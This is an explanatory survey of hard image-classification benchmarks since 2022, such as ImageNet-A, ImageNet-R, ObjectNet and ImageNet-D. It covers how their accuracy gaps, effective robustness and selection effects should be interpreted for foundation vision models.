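# Image benchmarks built since 2022 to challenge foundation vision models

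## The earlier hard-image tests and how large models overtook them

An image benchmark is a fixed set of labelled pictures that researchers use to compare computer vision models. Since 2022, several groups have built benchmarks meant to be hard for foundation vision models, which are large models trained on broad image data, often with text attached, and then reused for many tasks. These benchmarks follow an older family of difficult tests based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Classifiers from the 2010s did very badly on the older tests, but large models from the 2020s score well on most of them, and researchers disagree about why.

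### ImageNet and the ways of testing a model on it

Standard ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some as broad as "strawberry" and some as narrow as "Norwich terrier". Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that matched each class. About 1.28 million images are for training. The usual test set, called the validation set, has another 50,000, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), and some of its labels are wrong or ambiguous.

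The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's single best answer matches the label.

Researchers obtain that answer in different ways. In supervised classification, the model trains on ImageNet's labelled images and learns to output a score for each of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2016, is the usual example. Zero-shot classification skips this training. OpenAI's CLIP, published in 2021, trained on about 400 million captioned images and learned to represent pictures and matching text as nearby vectors in a shared space. To classify a picture, the tester puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the class whose phrase is closest to the picture in that space.

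Some foundation models, such as Meta's DINOv2, learn from images alone, so they cannot match images to text. Testers instead use linear probing, which means freezing the model and training one linear layer on its features with ImageNet's labels. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists 86.5% on ImageNet for the largest DINOv2 with linear probing. The linear layer is trained on the benchmark's training images, which a zero-shot model may not have seen, so the two scores do not measure quite the same ability.

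### Six harder test sets

ImageNet-V2, the mildest of the older tests, makes no deliberate change to the kind of images used. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure and gathered 10,000 new images from Flickr, with the same labelling instructions and a similar range of upload dates. They wanted to know whether years of tuning against one test set had produced models that fitted only that set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates from their pool, accuracy returned almost exactly to the old levels, so small choices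 in picking images can evidently move a score by several points. According to Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a later correction for statistical bias in the selection reduces the original drop to 3.6%.

ImageNet-C is a corrupted version of the ImageNet validation set. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the images, each at five strengths. Because some corruptions, such as fog, hide an object more than others, such as a change in brightness, they divided a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averaged the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on this scale, where AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. The benchmark was meant to test models on corruptions absent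 from their training, so they discouraged training on the same 15.

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture and discarded the picture if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then capped how often any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear, and chose the final 7,500 images by eye. For the dragonfly class, the ResNet-50 filter reduced 81,413 downloads to 8,925, the cap reduced those to 1,452, and manual selection left 80. They wanted to remove pictures that a model can classify by a shortcut, such as predicting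 "cow" from a green pasture. They estimated human accuracy on the final images at roughly 90%.

Two further sets replace photographs with other kinds of picture. ImageNet's annotators had worked under the instruction "photos only, no painting, no drawings". For ImageNet-R (for "renditions"), Hendrycks and colleagues instead searched mainly Flickr for images such as cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students checked the images, and the resulting set has 30,000 images in 200 classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them, against 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

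*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether a classifier uses an object's overall structure or only local colour and texture. The dataset covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes with sketch-like images and is the same size as the ImageNet validation set. People recognise objects in line drawings about as quickly as in photographs, so a large drop in accuracy from the validation set to the sketches suggests that a model relies on different cues from people.

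ObjectNet, also from 2019, consists of photographs with randomised backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a model cannot exploit people's habit of photographing certain objects in certain places. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues compared this approach to the controls in a scientific experiment. Crowdworkers took about 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, according to Codesota's *ObjectNet* entry, and about 113 of those classes are also in ImageNet. There is no training set. ObjectNet's makers wanted to test specific manipulations, and "not to just create images that are difficult for arbitrary reasons", as quoted in TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019). They measured a 40 to 45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks.

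### The rise in scores

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet-50 and a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on most of these sets. The table compares their results with those of Perception Encoder, a Meta model released by Bolya and colleagues in 2025, whose image encoder has 1.9 billion parameters. Figures are top-1 accuracy in per cent. ResNet-50 is supervised and the other two are zero-shot.

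| Test set | ResNet-50 (2016) | CLIP ViT-L/14 (2021) | Perception Encoder G (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.75 | 75.03 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21 | 71.28 | 92.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 35.39 | 87.74 | 96.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.91 | 58.23 | 76.5 |
| ObjectNet | 36.18 | 66.32 | 88.2 |

ResNet-50 and CLIP perform equally well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP leads by 30 points on ObjectNet and by 52 on ImageNet-R. Its 71-point lead on ImageNet-A exaggerates the difference, because the makers of that set removed the images ResNet-50 recognised. ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero there, and even the much weaker AlexNet gets 1.75%. Some of the later gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet may also come from the objects tending to be in the centre of the frame.

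The last column uses a different test protocol with larger input images, so only the broad trend can be compared across columns. For ObjectNet, Bolya and colleagues use the 113 classes shared with ImageNet. On all 313 classes, their model's score drops to 79.0%. Taesiri and colleagues say they use 313 classes, but their reported chance level of 31.85% for 36 guesses fits 113.

By 2025, models had little room left to improve on some of these sets. On ImageNet-A, the Meta model passed the rough human estimate of 90%. On ImageNet-R, Bolya and colleagues list 96.5% for their own model, 96.6% for Google's SigLIP 2 and 96.5% for CoCa, an older Google model. This is called saturation, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum, or to one another, that a test no longer separates them.

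### Better generalisation or familiar images

One possible explanation for the rise is that large models generalise better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, argues that a zero-shot model should not rely on patterns that hold only in ImageNet, because it was never trained on that dataset in particular. The paper supports this with a measure called effective robustness. Among ImageNet-trained models, accuracy on ordinary images predicts accuracy on a shifted test set fairly well, and effective robustness is any accuracy a model achieves beyond that prediction. Zero-shot CLIP models had high effective robustness, and across seven test sets they shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

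The other reading is that the test images stopped being unusual. A sketch is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, for a model that has seen only photographs, but not for one trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. This problem appeared with ImageNet-R in 2020. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with ten times the labelled data, barely helped on renditions, while pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures, which include renditions, could help. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) extend the point to ImageNet-C in *LAION-C*. They searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur and weather. Their examples show that such pictures exist in the training data, but not how much they contribute to a model's score.

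Measuring the contribution requires retraining, which Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They first compared images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in LAION to as much as 69% on duplicated ones. That correlation alone proves little, since a typical-looking sketch may both be easy to recognise and have many near neighbours.

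So for each test image they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar than that. The remaining data resembled the test set no more closely than ImageNet does. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.78% on the sketches, down from 50.21%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score only about 14%. Copies and close look-alikes therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 are overall about as similar to LAION as to ImageNet's training set. For each, the same procedure removed fewer than 300,000 images and changed accuracy on that test set by less than half a percentage point.

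Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged a limit to the deletion. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they removed very similar sketches of dogs but left everything else, including sketches of cats, so the model could still learn what sketches look like. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a second study from largely the same group, removed the whole genre. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, added labelled images from the test sets, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION data, some 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the data from the 2023 experiment.

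They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier marked as natural and compared it with one trained on 57 million random LAION images. They tested both models on the benchmarks after removing stray images of the wrong kind.

| Training data (57 million images) | Natural photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Random LAION images | 36.99% | 39.58% |
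| Natural images, 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |

When models are trained without renditions, their accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while their accuracy on photographs does not fall. The proportional drop stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this as a sign that the result holds at larger scale. That is reasonable but remains an extrapolation, since their models are much smaller and less accurate than those in the table of scores. They also found some transfer between the genres, as a model that had seen more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

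The 2024 result overturns the more optimistic 2023 conclusion about ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP does well on those two sets largely because its training data included art and drawings, even if not those particular ones. Renditions cannot explain its robustness on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, because the CLIP model trained only on natural images kept its full effective robustness on photographic tests. Neither study could determine whether the web data contain enough oddly posed or cluttered photographs to make these tests familiar, because nobody has a clear rule for sorting such photographs from ordinary ones.

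### Four ways of restoring difficulty

Either reading leaves the older sets less useful for testing new models, and benchmark builders have looked for other sources of hard images. Some use diffusion models to generate images from text descriptions, which lets them place an object on a background where few people would photograph it. Others combine hard images from existing test sets. Taesiri and colleagues, for example, collected those that CLIP still misclassified. This approach needs no new pictures but keeps any faulty labels from the old sets.

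A third approach is to vary one factor at a time, so that a drop in accuracy has an identifiable cause. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried this in 2020 with photographs of clothing, separately changing the garments' size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom. A fourth approach is to invent new distortions. Li and colleagues designed six, including a mosaic that rebuilds a photograph from other small pictures, and made them artificial enough to be rare even in LAION.

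## What a gap in accuracy can and cannot show

All these benchmarks report their main result as an accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = reference accuracy − the model's accuracy on the hard test

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on a hard test with its accuracy on ordinary images, its accuracy on a matched control set, the accuracy of human viewers, or the accuracy predicted from its results on ordinary images. For the same score on the hard test, the gap can be large in one of these comparisons and absent in another.

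### Choosing the reference

The easiest reference is the same model's accuracy on ordinary images, usually the ImageNet validation set. But the benchmark and the reference set may differ in several ways at once, including their classes, their sources and how carefully they were labelled. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) removed the difference in classes for ObjectNet by calculating the ImageNet reference on only the 113 shared classes.

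A matched control set differs from the hard test in only one property. Li and colleagues tested a large CLIP-based model on photographs from 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "chair". It scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs and 45.2% on mosaics made from photographs of the same classes. Both sets have the same source and answer options, so nearly all of the 54.6-point gap comes from the mosaic effect.

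Human accuracy provides a reference that does not depend on any model. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) trained five people for the full 1,000-class task. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNet-V2, the repeat collection from 2019. People did about equally well on both sets, so the gap widened because the models' accuracy dropped.

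### Effective robustness

Ranking models by their scores on a hard test can mislead, as Taori and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on a shifted test set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second scores higher on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

Effective robustness corrects for the difference in ordinary accuracy. For a model f, the formula is

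ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β(x) is the acc₂ expected of a standard model with acc₁ = x. A model whose acc₂ equals this expected value has ρ = 0.

To find β, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the results of standard ImageNet-trained models, after converting each accuracy to a logit:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

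β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Expit is the inverse of the logit, and w and b are the fitted parameters. Accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, and the logit scale stretches out both ends, so a rise from 98% to 99% is a larger change on that scale than one from 50% to 51%. The points lie closer to a straight line on this scale, especially when the models range from very weak to very strong, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) shows for several test sets.

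Zero-shot CLIP makes a convenient example. It scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNet-V2. For this pair of test sets, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. The calculation runs as follows:

- logit(0.762) = ln(0.762 / 0.238) = 1.164
- 0.9225 × 1.164 − 0.4896 = 0.584
- expit(0.584) = 0.642

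A standard model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy should therefore score about 64.2% on ImageNet-V2. CLIP scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.9 points. The gap between its accuracy on the two benchmarks is 6.1 points, about half the 12 points expected of a standard model.

A model with high effective robustness can still be less accurate than one with almost none. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* also reports results for CLIP with linear probing. This version scores 85.4% on ImageNet and 75.9% on ImageNet-V2, where the same curve predicts 75.8%. Its effective robustness is therefore almost zero, but it classifies more of the new images correctly than zero-shot CLIP does.

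The curve only summarizes the models it was fitted to. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) examines a similar rescaling, called probit, and warns that its good fit may be a coincidence, because two joined straight lines fit 66 ImageNet models equally well. Predictions for models far more accurate than those in the fit therefore deserve some caution.

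A bigger difficulty is deciding which images count as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when the ordinary test was drawn from YFCC. Each group did relatively badly on the other's ordinary images, which lowered its predicted score and so raised its apparent robustness.

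Shi and colleagues then predicted shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests together. Across four shifted test sets, the average effective robustness of their LAION-trained models fell from 5.96 points to zero. Larger LAION-trained models that they downloaded kept some advantage on ImageNet-R, where their effective robustness fell from 39.8 points to 7.5. The method requires knowing what data a model was trained on, so researchers cannot apply it directly to models whose makers keep that data private. Its result is consistent with the retraining experiments on renditions, because a CLIP model's accuracy on images like its own training data largely predicts its accuracy on drawings.

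### Images chosen because a model failed

A gap can also appear without any new failure of vision. The images may have been selected for difficulty, the labels may be wrong, the picture may no longer contain the needed information, or the answer format may have changed.

Suppose a model classifies 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a researcher publishes the 60 it missed as a new benchmark. The model's accuracy is 94% on the original set and 0% on the benchmark, although neither the model nor the photographs have changed.

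Suppose a second model also classifies 940 of the 1,000 images correctly. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it should get 94% of the 60 images the first model got wrong right, or about 56. If it makes exactly the same errors, it gets none of them right. The table adds a case in between and includes error consistency (κ), which *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced as a measure of shared errors.

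| Errors shared by the two models | Second model's accuracy on the 60 images | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 (independent errors) | 94% | 0 |
| 30 | 50% | 0.47 |
| 60 | 0% | 1 |

Calculating κ starts with the rate at which two independent models would both be right or both be wrong. For accuracies p and q, this expected rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), or 0.887 when both are 94%. κ is the actual rate of agreement minus the expected rate, divided by the largest possible excess, which here is 1 − 0.887 = 0.113. With 30 shared errors, the models agree on 940 of the 1,000 images, so κ is (0.940 − 0.887) / 0.113 = 0.47.

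Both models are equally accurate in every row, so the second model's score on the 60 images measures only how many errors it shares with the first. Shared errors may still be worth studying, because they can reveal a weakness common to many models. They can also reveal a wrong label, which causes the correct answer of every model that recognises the object to be marked as an error.

Real networks share many errors. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet-trained networks with human observers on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. In all three experiments, different networks made errors on the same images more consistently than different people did. On the drawings and the mixed pictures, the overlap between the networks' errors and people's was barely above chance.

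Comparing models with people does not remove the effect of selection. If a model and a person are each right on 94% of 1,000 photographs, and their errors are independent, the person will score about 94% on the 60 photographs the model got wrong. A benchmark made of those 60 would show a gap of about 94 points, because the model scores 0% on them, even though the two are equally accurate on the full set.

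ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, shows a similar effect. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each further point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Accuracy initially dropped less on test sets collected without such a filter, but later models closed those gaps much more slowly.

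To control for selection, benchmark makers can draw a fresh sample from the same source without looking at any model's answers. In the invented example, the first model would again score about 94% on another 1,000 photographs. If the makers believe that strange backgrounds cause the errors, they can collect new images with strange backgrounds, keep all of them, and compare accuracy on these with accuracy on images with ordinary backgrounds. Testing a model that wasn't used in the selection is a weaker check, because it may make the same errors as the filter.

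Selection can distort a gap even when no model is used to select the images. The images in ImageNet-V2 were chosen to match the originals on selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agree that a picture shows its class. This share was estimated from about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will also show ten heads, but they will not keep landing heads on later flips.

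Some poor candidate images got high ratings by luck. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image again, and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Their correction for this bias cut the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6. Trained people had done about equally well on both sets, so human accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

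### Wrong labels, missing information and changed answers

If an image's label names something that is not in the picture, a model that gives a correct answer will be marked wrong. To control for this, people can relabel the images without knowing the models' answers. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) started with ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on these images, and about half of their errors were on images with wrong labels. The same models scored 44% on 444 of the images that two human relabelling projects agreed showed only the labelled class. Some of that rise may come from leaving out pictures with several objects, which are hard to score with one label. The models still got most of the verified images wrong, so bad labels do not explain all of their errors.

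Relabelling can also change how robust a group of models appears. On ImageNet-Hard, the set of older test images that CLIP misclassified, Guo found that correcting the labels raised the effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models from −3.7 to +2.1 points. But AI systems supplied some of those corrections. On the half of the benchmark that humans corrected, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4 and stayed negative.

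Even when the label is right, a distortion or obstruction can remove what a viewer needs to recognise the object. Researchers can check for this by showing people the same images, or by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on other images with the same distortion. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had scored 45.2% on mosaics in this way, and its accuracy rose to 80.6%, so the mosaics must contain much of the information needed. The remaining errors are harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or the model may not have learned to use it.

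The answer format affects accuracy because a model can only choose from the answers it is given. YouTube-BB, a test set of video frames, has a "person" class, but ImageNet has no general class for people. To test ImageNet models on this class, researchers combined the models' scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver". A model that fails under this rule may still detect people well.

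CLIP can use the test set's own class names instead of ImageNet's. This raised its average effective robustness by 5 points over several test sets, mostly through large gains on a few of them. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points even on ObjectNet, whose classes were meant to overlap closely with ImageNet's. A controlled comparison uses the same class names, number of options, instructions and marking rule for the hard and reference images. The number of options matters because it determines the score expected from guessing.

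### Tests that people also fail

If people and models both score badly on a set of images, the result does not show a weakness in the models, because blank images would also produce low scores. But human failure does not prove that the images are unreadable either, since people may see what is in a picture without knowing its name. This happened in the CLIP study, where five people sorted 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds, with "I don't know" as an extra option. They averaged 53.7%, while CLIP scored 93.5%. After they saw one sample photograph of each breed, their average rose to 75.7%, and almost all of the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about.

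To show that a model has a weakness, researchers need evidence that the right answer can be recovered from the image. Li and colleagues provide such evidence for a distortion called Stickers, which covers parts of a photograph with patches from other pictures. The best model far outperformed the best of their 19 human observers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds, so it has no weakness on this test compared with people. But fine-tuning on the distortions raised another model's accuracy on Stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, so the images contained much more usable information than that model had been using.

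The fine-tuned model was trained on more than 336,000 images with these distortions, so it may have learned cues that no person would use. Li and colleagues accept this objection and treat the model's score as an upper limit that normal models should not be expected to reach. A test that people fail can still show that models do not use some of the information in the images, but only if someone has shown that the information is there.

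## ImageNet-D: generated images that four models got wrong

ImageNet-D is a test set of 4,835 computer-generated pictures of everyday objects with varied backgrounds, textures or materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated a large pool of pictures and kept only those that four chosen models all misclassified. Other models also did badly on these pictures, and the paper's control experiments help show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the selection. Rusak et al. (2022) had already used the name ImageNet-D for a separate dataset of paintings, clip art, sketches and other kinds of image, which can cause confusion.

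Zhang and colleagues wanted to control what varies between test images without having to photograph them. ObjectNet had needed 5,982 workers, and tests collected from the web are limited to images already posted there. Earlier synthetic tests took less work but were cruder. For ImageNet-9, researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds of others, often leaving visible distortions. The method used for Stylized-ImageNet changed the texture of existing photographs but could not give them new backgrounds.

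### From prompts to test images

Each picture started as a short text prompt that combined an object class with one nuisance factor, a property that can change without changing the right label. Zhang and colleagues used the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. They took the backgrounds, textures and materials from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts, and paired each one with every class.

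| Nuisance factor | Number of options | Example prompt | Images in the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | "A backpack in the wheat field" | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | "A knitted backpack" | 498 |
| Material | 32 | "A backpack made of leather" | 573 |

This gives 113 × (468 + 47 + 32) = 61,811 combinations. Many of them, like the leather backpack, are not strange at all.

Zhang and colleagues gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model with publicly available weights. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided at each step by a numerical encoding of the prompt. They labelled each picture with the class in its prompt. These labels can be wrong because the model sometimes leaves out or garbles part of a prompt. The model's documentation, Stability AI's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists as a weakness prompts that combine several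 elements, such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere".

The next step kept an image only if four models all misclassified it. Three of the models were versions of CLIP, and the fourth was a supervised ResNet-50. Two of the CLIP models were ViT-L/14 networks with different input resolutions, and the third used a ResNet-50 as its image encoder.

Graduate students first checked the remaining pictures, aiming to keep only clear ones that matched their label and showed a single class. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each picture with the name of its intended class and answered yes or no to whether they could recognise the object and whether the thing in the picture could be used as that object. The second question allowed for objects whose odd material or texture made them look unfamiliar.

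Each task had up to 20 pictures, including hidden checks: an easy picture of the right class, a picture of a different class and two pictures that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed any check. The 679 workers who passed completed 1,540 tasks, and their agreement on a sample of the final images was 91.09%.

That percentage is not a human accuracy score, because the workers already knew the intended class and only had to confirm it, whereas a classifier has to find the class in a long list. Neither of the two questions covered whether a model's answer might also fit. In one example, CLIP calls a painted ladle a mixing bowl. A worker who accepts "ladle" has not ruled out that a bowl is also visible. The benchmark depends on the students' round to rule that out.

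The 4,835 test images are at most about 4% of what Zhang and colleagues generated, since they used another 111,098 generated pictures, which the filter models had classified correctly, in a separate experiment. The test images are spread unevenly over the classes, and 78% of them test backgrounds, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on backgrounds.

### Scores at release

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for six of them, as published in 2024. The last three are multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in free text.

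| Model | Answer format | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (supervised) | Class list | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.64 |
| ViT-L/16 (supervised) | Class list | 68.67 | 32.70 | 9.27 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (zero-shot) | Class list | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | Two options | 79.32 | 76.02 | 49.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two options | 89.08 | 78.66 | 71.95 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Two options | 88.77 | 77.57 | 71.96 |

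The first three models are about equally accurate on ImageNet, and all of them lose at least 46 points on ImageNet-D. CLIP still does better than the two supervised models, even though the images should be hardest for CLIP-like models, since three of the four models used to select them were CLIP models.

The multimodal models scored much higher, but on an easier task. Free-text answers are hard to match to a fixed list of classes, so Zhang and colleagues asked each model for the main object in the image and offered two answers, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest. Random guessing would score 50%, so LLaVA's 49.65% is no better than chance.

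A rough correction for guessing makes the scores easier to compare. Suppose a model recognises a share k of the objects and picks at random for the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1

For MiniGPT-4, this gives k = 0.78 on ImageNet and 0.44 on ImageNet-D, so the published drop of 16.8 points corresponds to a drop of about 34 points in the share of objects recognised. For LLaVA, k falls from 0.59 to about zero.

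The correction assumes that a model which fails to recognise the object is equally likely to choose either option, which is doubtful here. CLIP ViT-L/14 was one of the filters, so it got every ImageNet-D picture wrong, and the wrong option is always the answer it gave. On an ordinary photograph that CLIP classifies correctly, the wrong option is only its second choice. The wrong options are therefore more plausible on ImageNet-D than on ImageNet, at least to a model that represents images as CLIP does.

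LLaVA is such a model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced it, describes a language model connected to the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. This may explain why LLaVA scored well below chance on two parts of the test, with 40.53% on textures and 36.28% on materials. It appears to have often chosen the same wrong answer as CLIP.

However, models that share an encoder with a filter do not always score so low. LLaVA-1.5 uses the higher-resolution CLIP ViT-L, which was also a filter, and scored 22 points more than LLaVA. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the main changes as a different connector between the encoder and language model and added training on questions about images. The encoder's output probably contained some information needed to identify the objects that LLaVA did not use.

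The choice of language model may also affect scores, so a low score on the two-option question is not necessarily a failure of vision. Zhang and colleagues note that LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the series, scored 64.76% on ImageNet-D, below LLaVA-1.5, although it does better on MMMU, a test of expert-level questions with images. That version of LLaVA-NeXT was built on a language model with 34 billion parameters. Another version, built on the same 13-billion-parameter language model as LLaVA-1.5, scored 72.9%, slightly above LLaVA-1.5.

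### Failures that carry over to other models

Zhang and colleagues wanted ImageNet-D to contain generated images that would be hard for models they had not yet tested, rather than a random sample. Their main argument is that the failures of a few known models can be used to find such images. They call a failure transferable if images that those models get wrong also lower the accuracy of models not used in the selection.

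To test this, Zhang and colleagues built test sets using between one and eight filter models and measured the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 on each. All three became less accurate as the number of filters grew, but the decline slowed after four, the number used for the final benchmark. They describe the human checks as a later step, so part of the decline may come from pictures that did not show the intended object.

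The scores on the checked images are better evidence. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 95% of the unscreened pictures correctly. If CLIP ViT-B/16 were about as good on those pictures and its errors were unrelated to those of the screening models, it should also get about 95% of ImageNet-D right, but it scored 21.9%. The supervised models that weren't used for screening scored between 7% and 15%, although only one of the screening models was supervised. Different models evidently fail on many of the same pictures. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain most of this overlap, because people had checked the pictures.

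MiniGPT-4 provides a more independent test than LLaVA. According to *MiniGPT-4* (2023), the model uses the image encoder of BLIP-2, an earlier model, which was not among the filters. Its accuracy was about 72% each for backgrounds, textures and materials, compared with 88.77% on ImageNet. The images' difficulty transfers to this model, but much less than to the classifiers, even after the rough correction for guessing.

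Later models also score low on ImageNet-D. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) report 19.69% for a group of classifiers that includes DINOv2 and SigLIP, and they attribute the low score to how the images were selected.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the errors. They had CLIP retrieve the ImageNet photographs most similar to pictures from ImageNet-D. When a picture had an unusual background, the retrieved photographs often showed a similar background, or an object usually found there, instead of the object in the picture. CLIP's wrong labels fit this pattern, such as "tennis racket" for a plunger on a badminton court and "swimming trunks" for the bench in the swimming pool. These examples make it plausible that CLIP relies on background, but they do not show how many of the errors this causes.

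### An easy pool before the screen

CLIP ViT-L/14's accuracy on the whole pool before screening shows how difficult the combinations of object and nuisance factor are in general.

| Images | Accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.64% |
| ObjectNet photographs | 66.91% |
| Generated, varied backgrounds | 95.79% |
| Generated, varied textures | 94.02% |
| Generated, varied materials | 93.75% |

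CLIP did far better on the generated pictures than on ordinary photographs. It misclassified about 25% of the ImageNet photographs but only 4% of the pictures with varied backgrounds. So changing the background, texture or material in this way did not make objects hard for CLIP to recognise. The screen created the large gap by keeping only the rare failures.

The screening also affects a comparison with ObjectNet. Zhang and colleagues observe that models score lower on ImageNet-D, where each prompt specifies one unusual property, than on ObjectNet, where several properties vary at once. But ObjectNet still includes the photographs that models recognised. On the generated images before screening, CLIP scores about 27 to 29 points higher than on ObjectNet.

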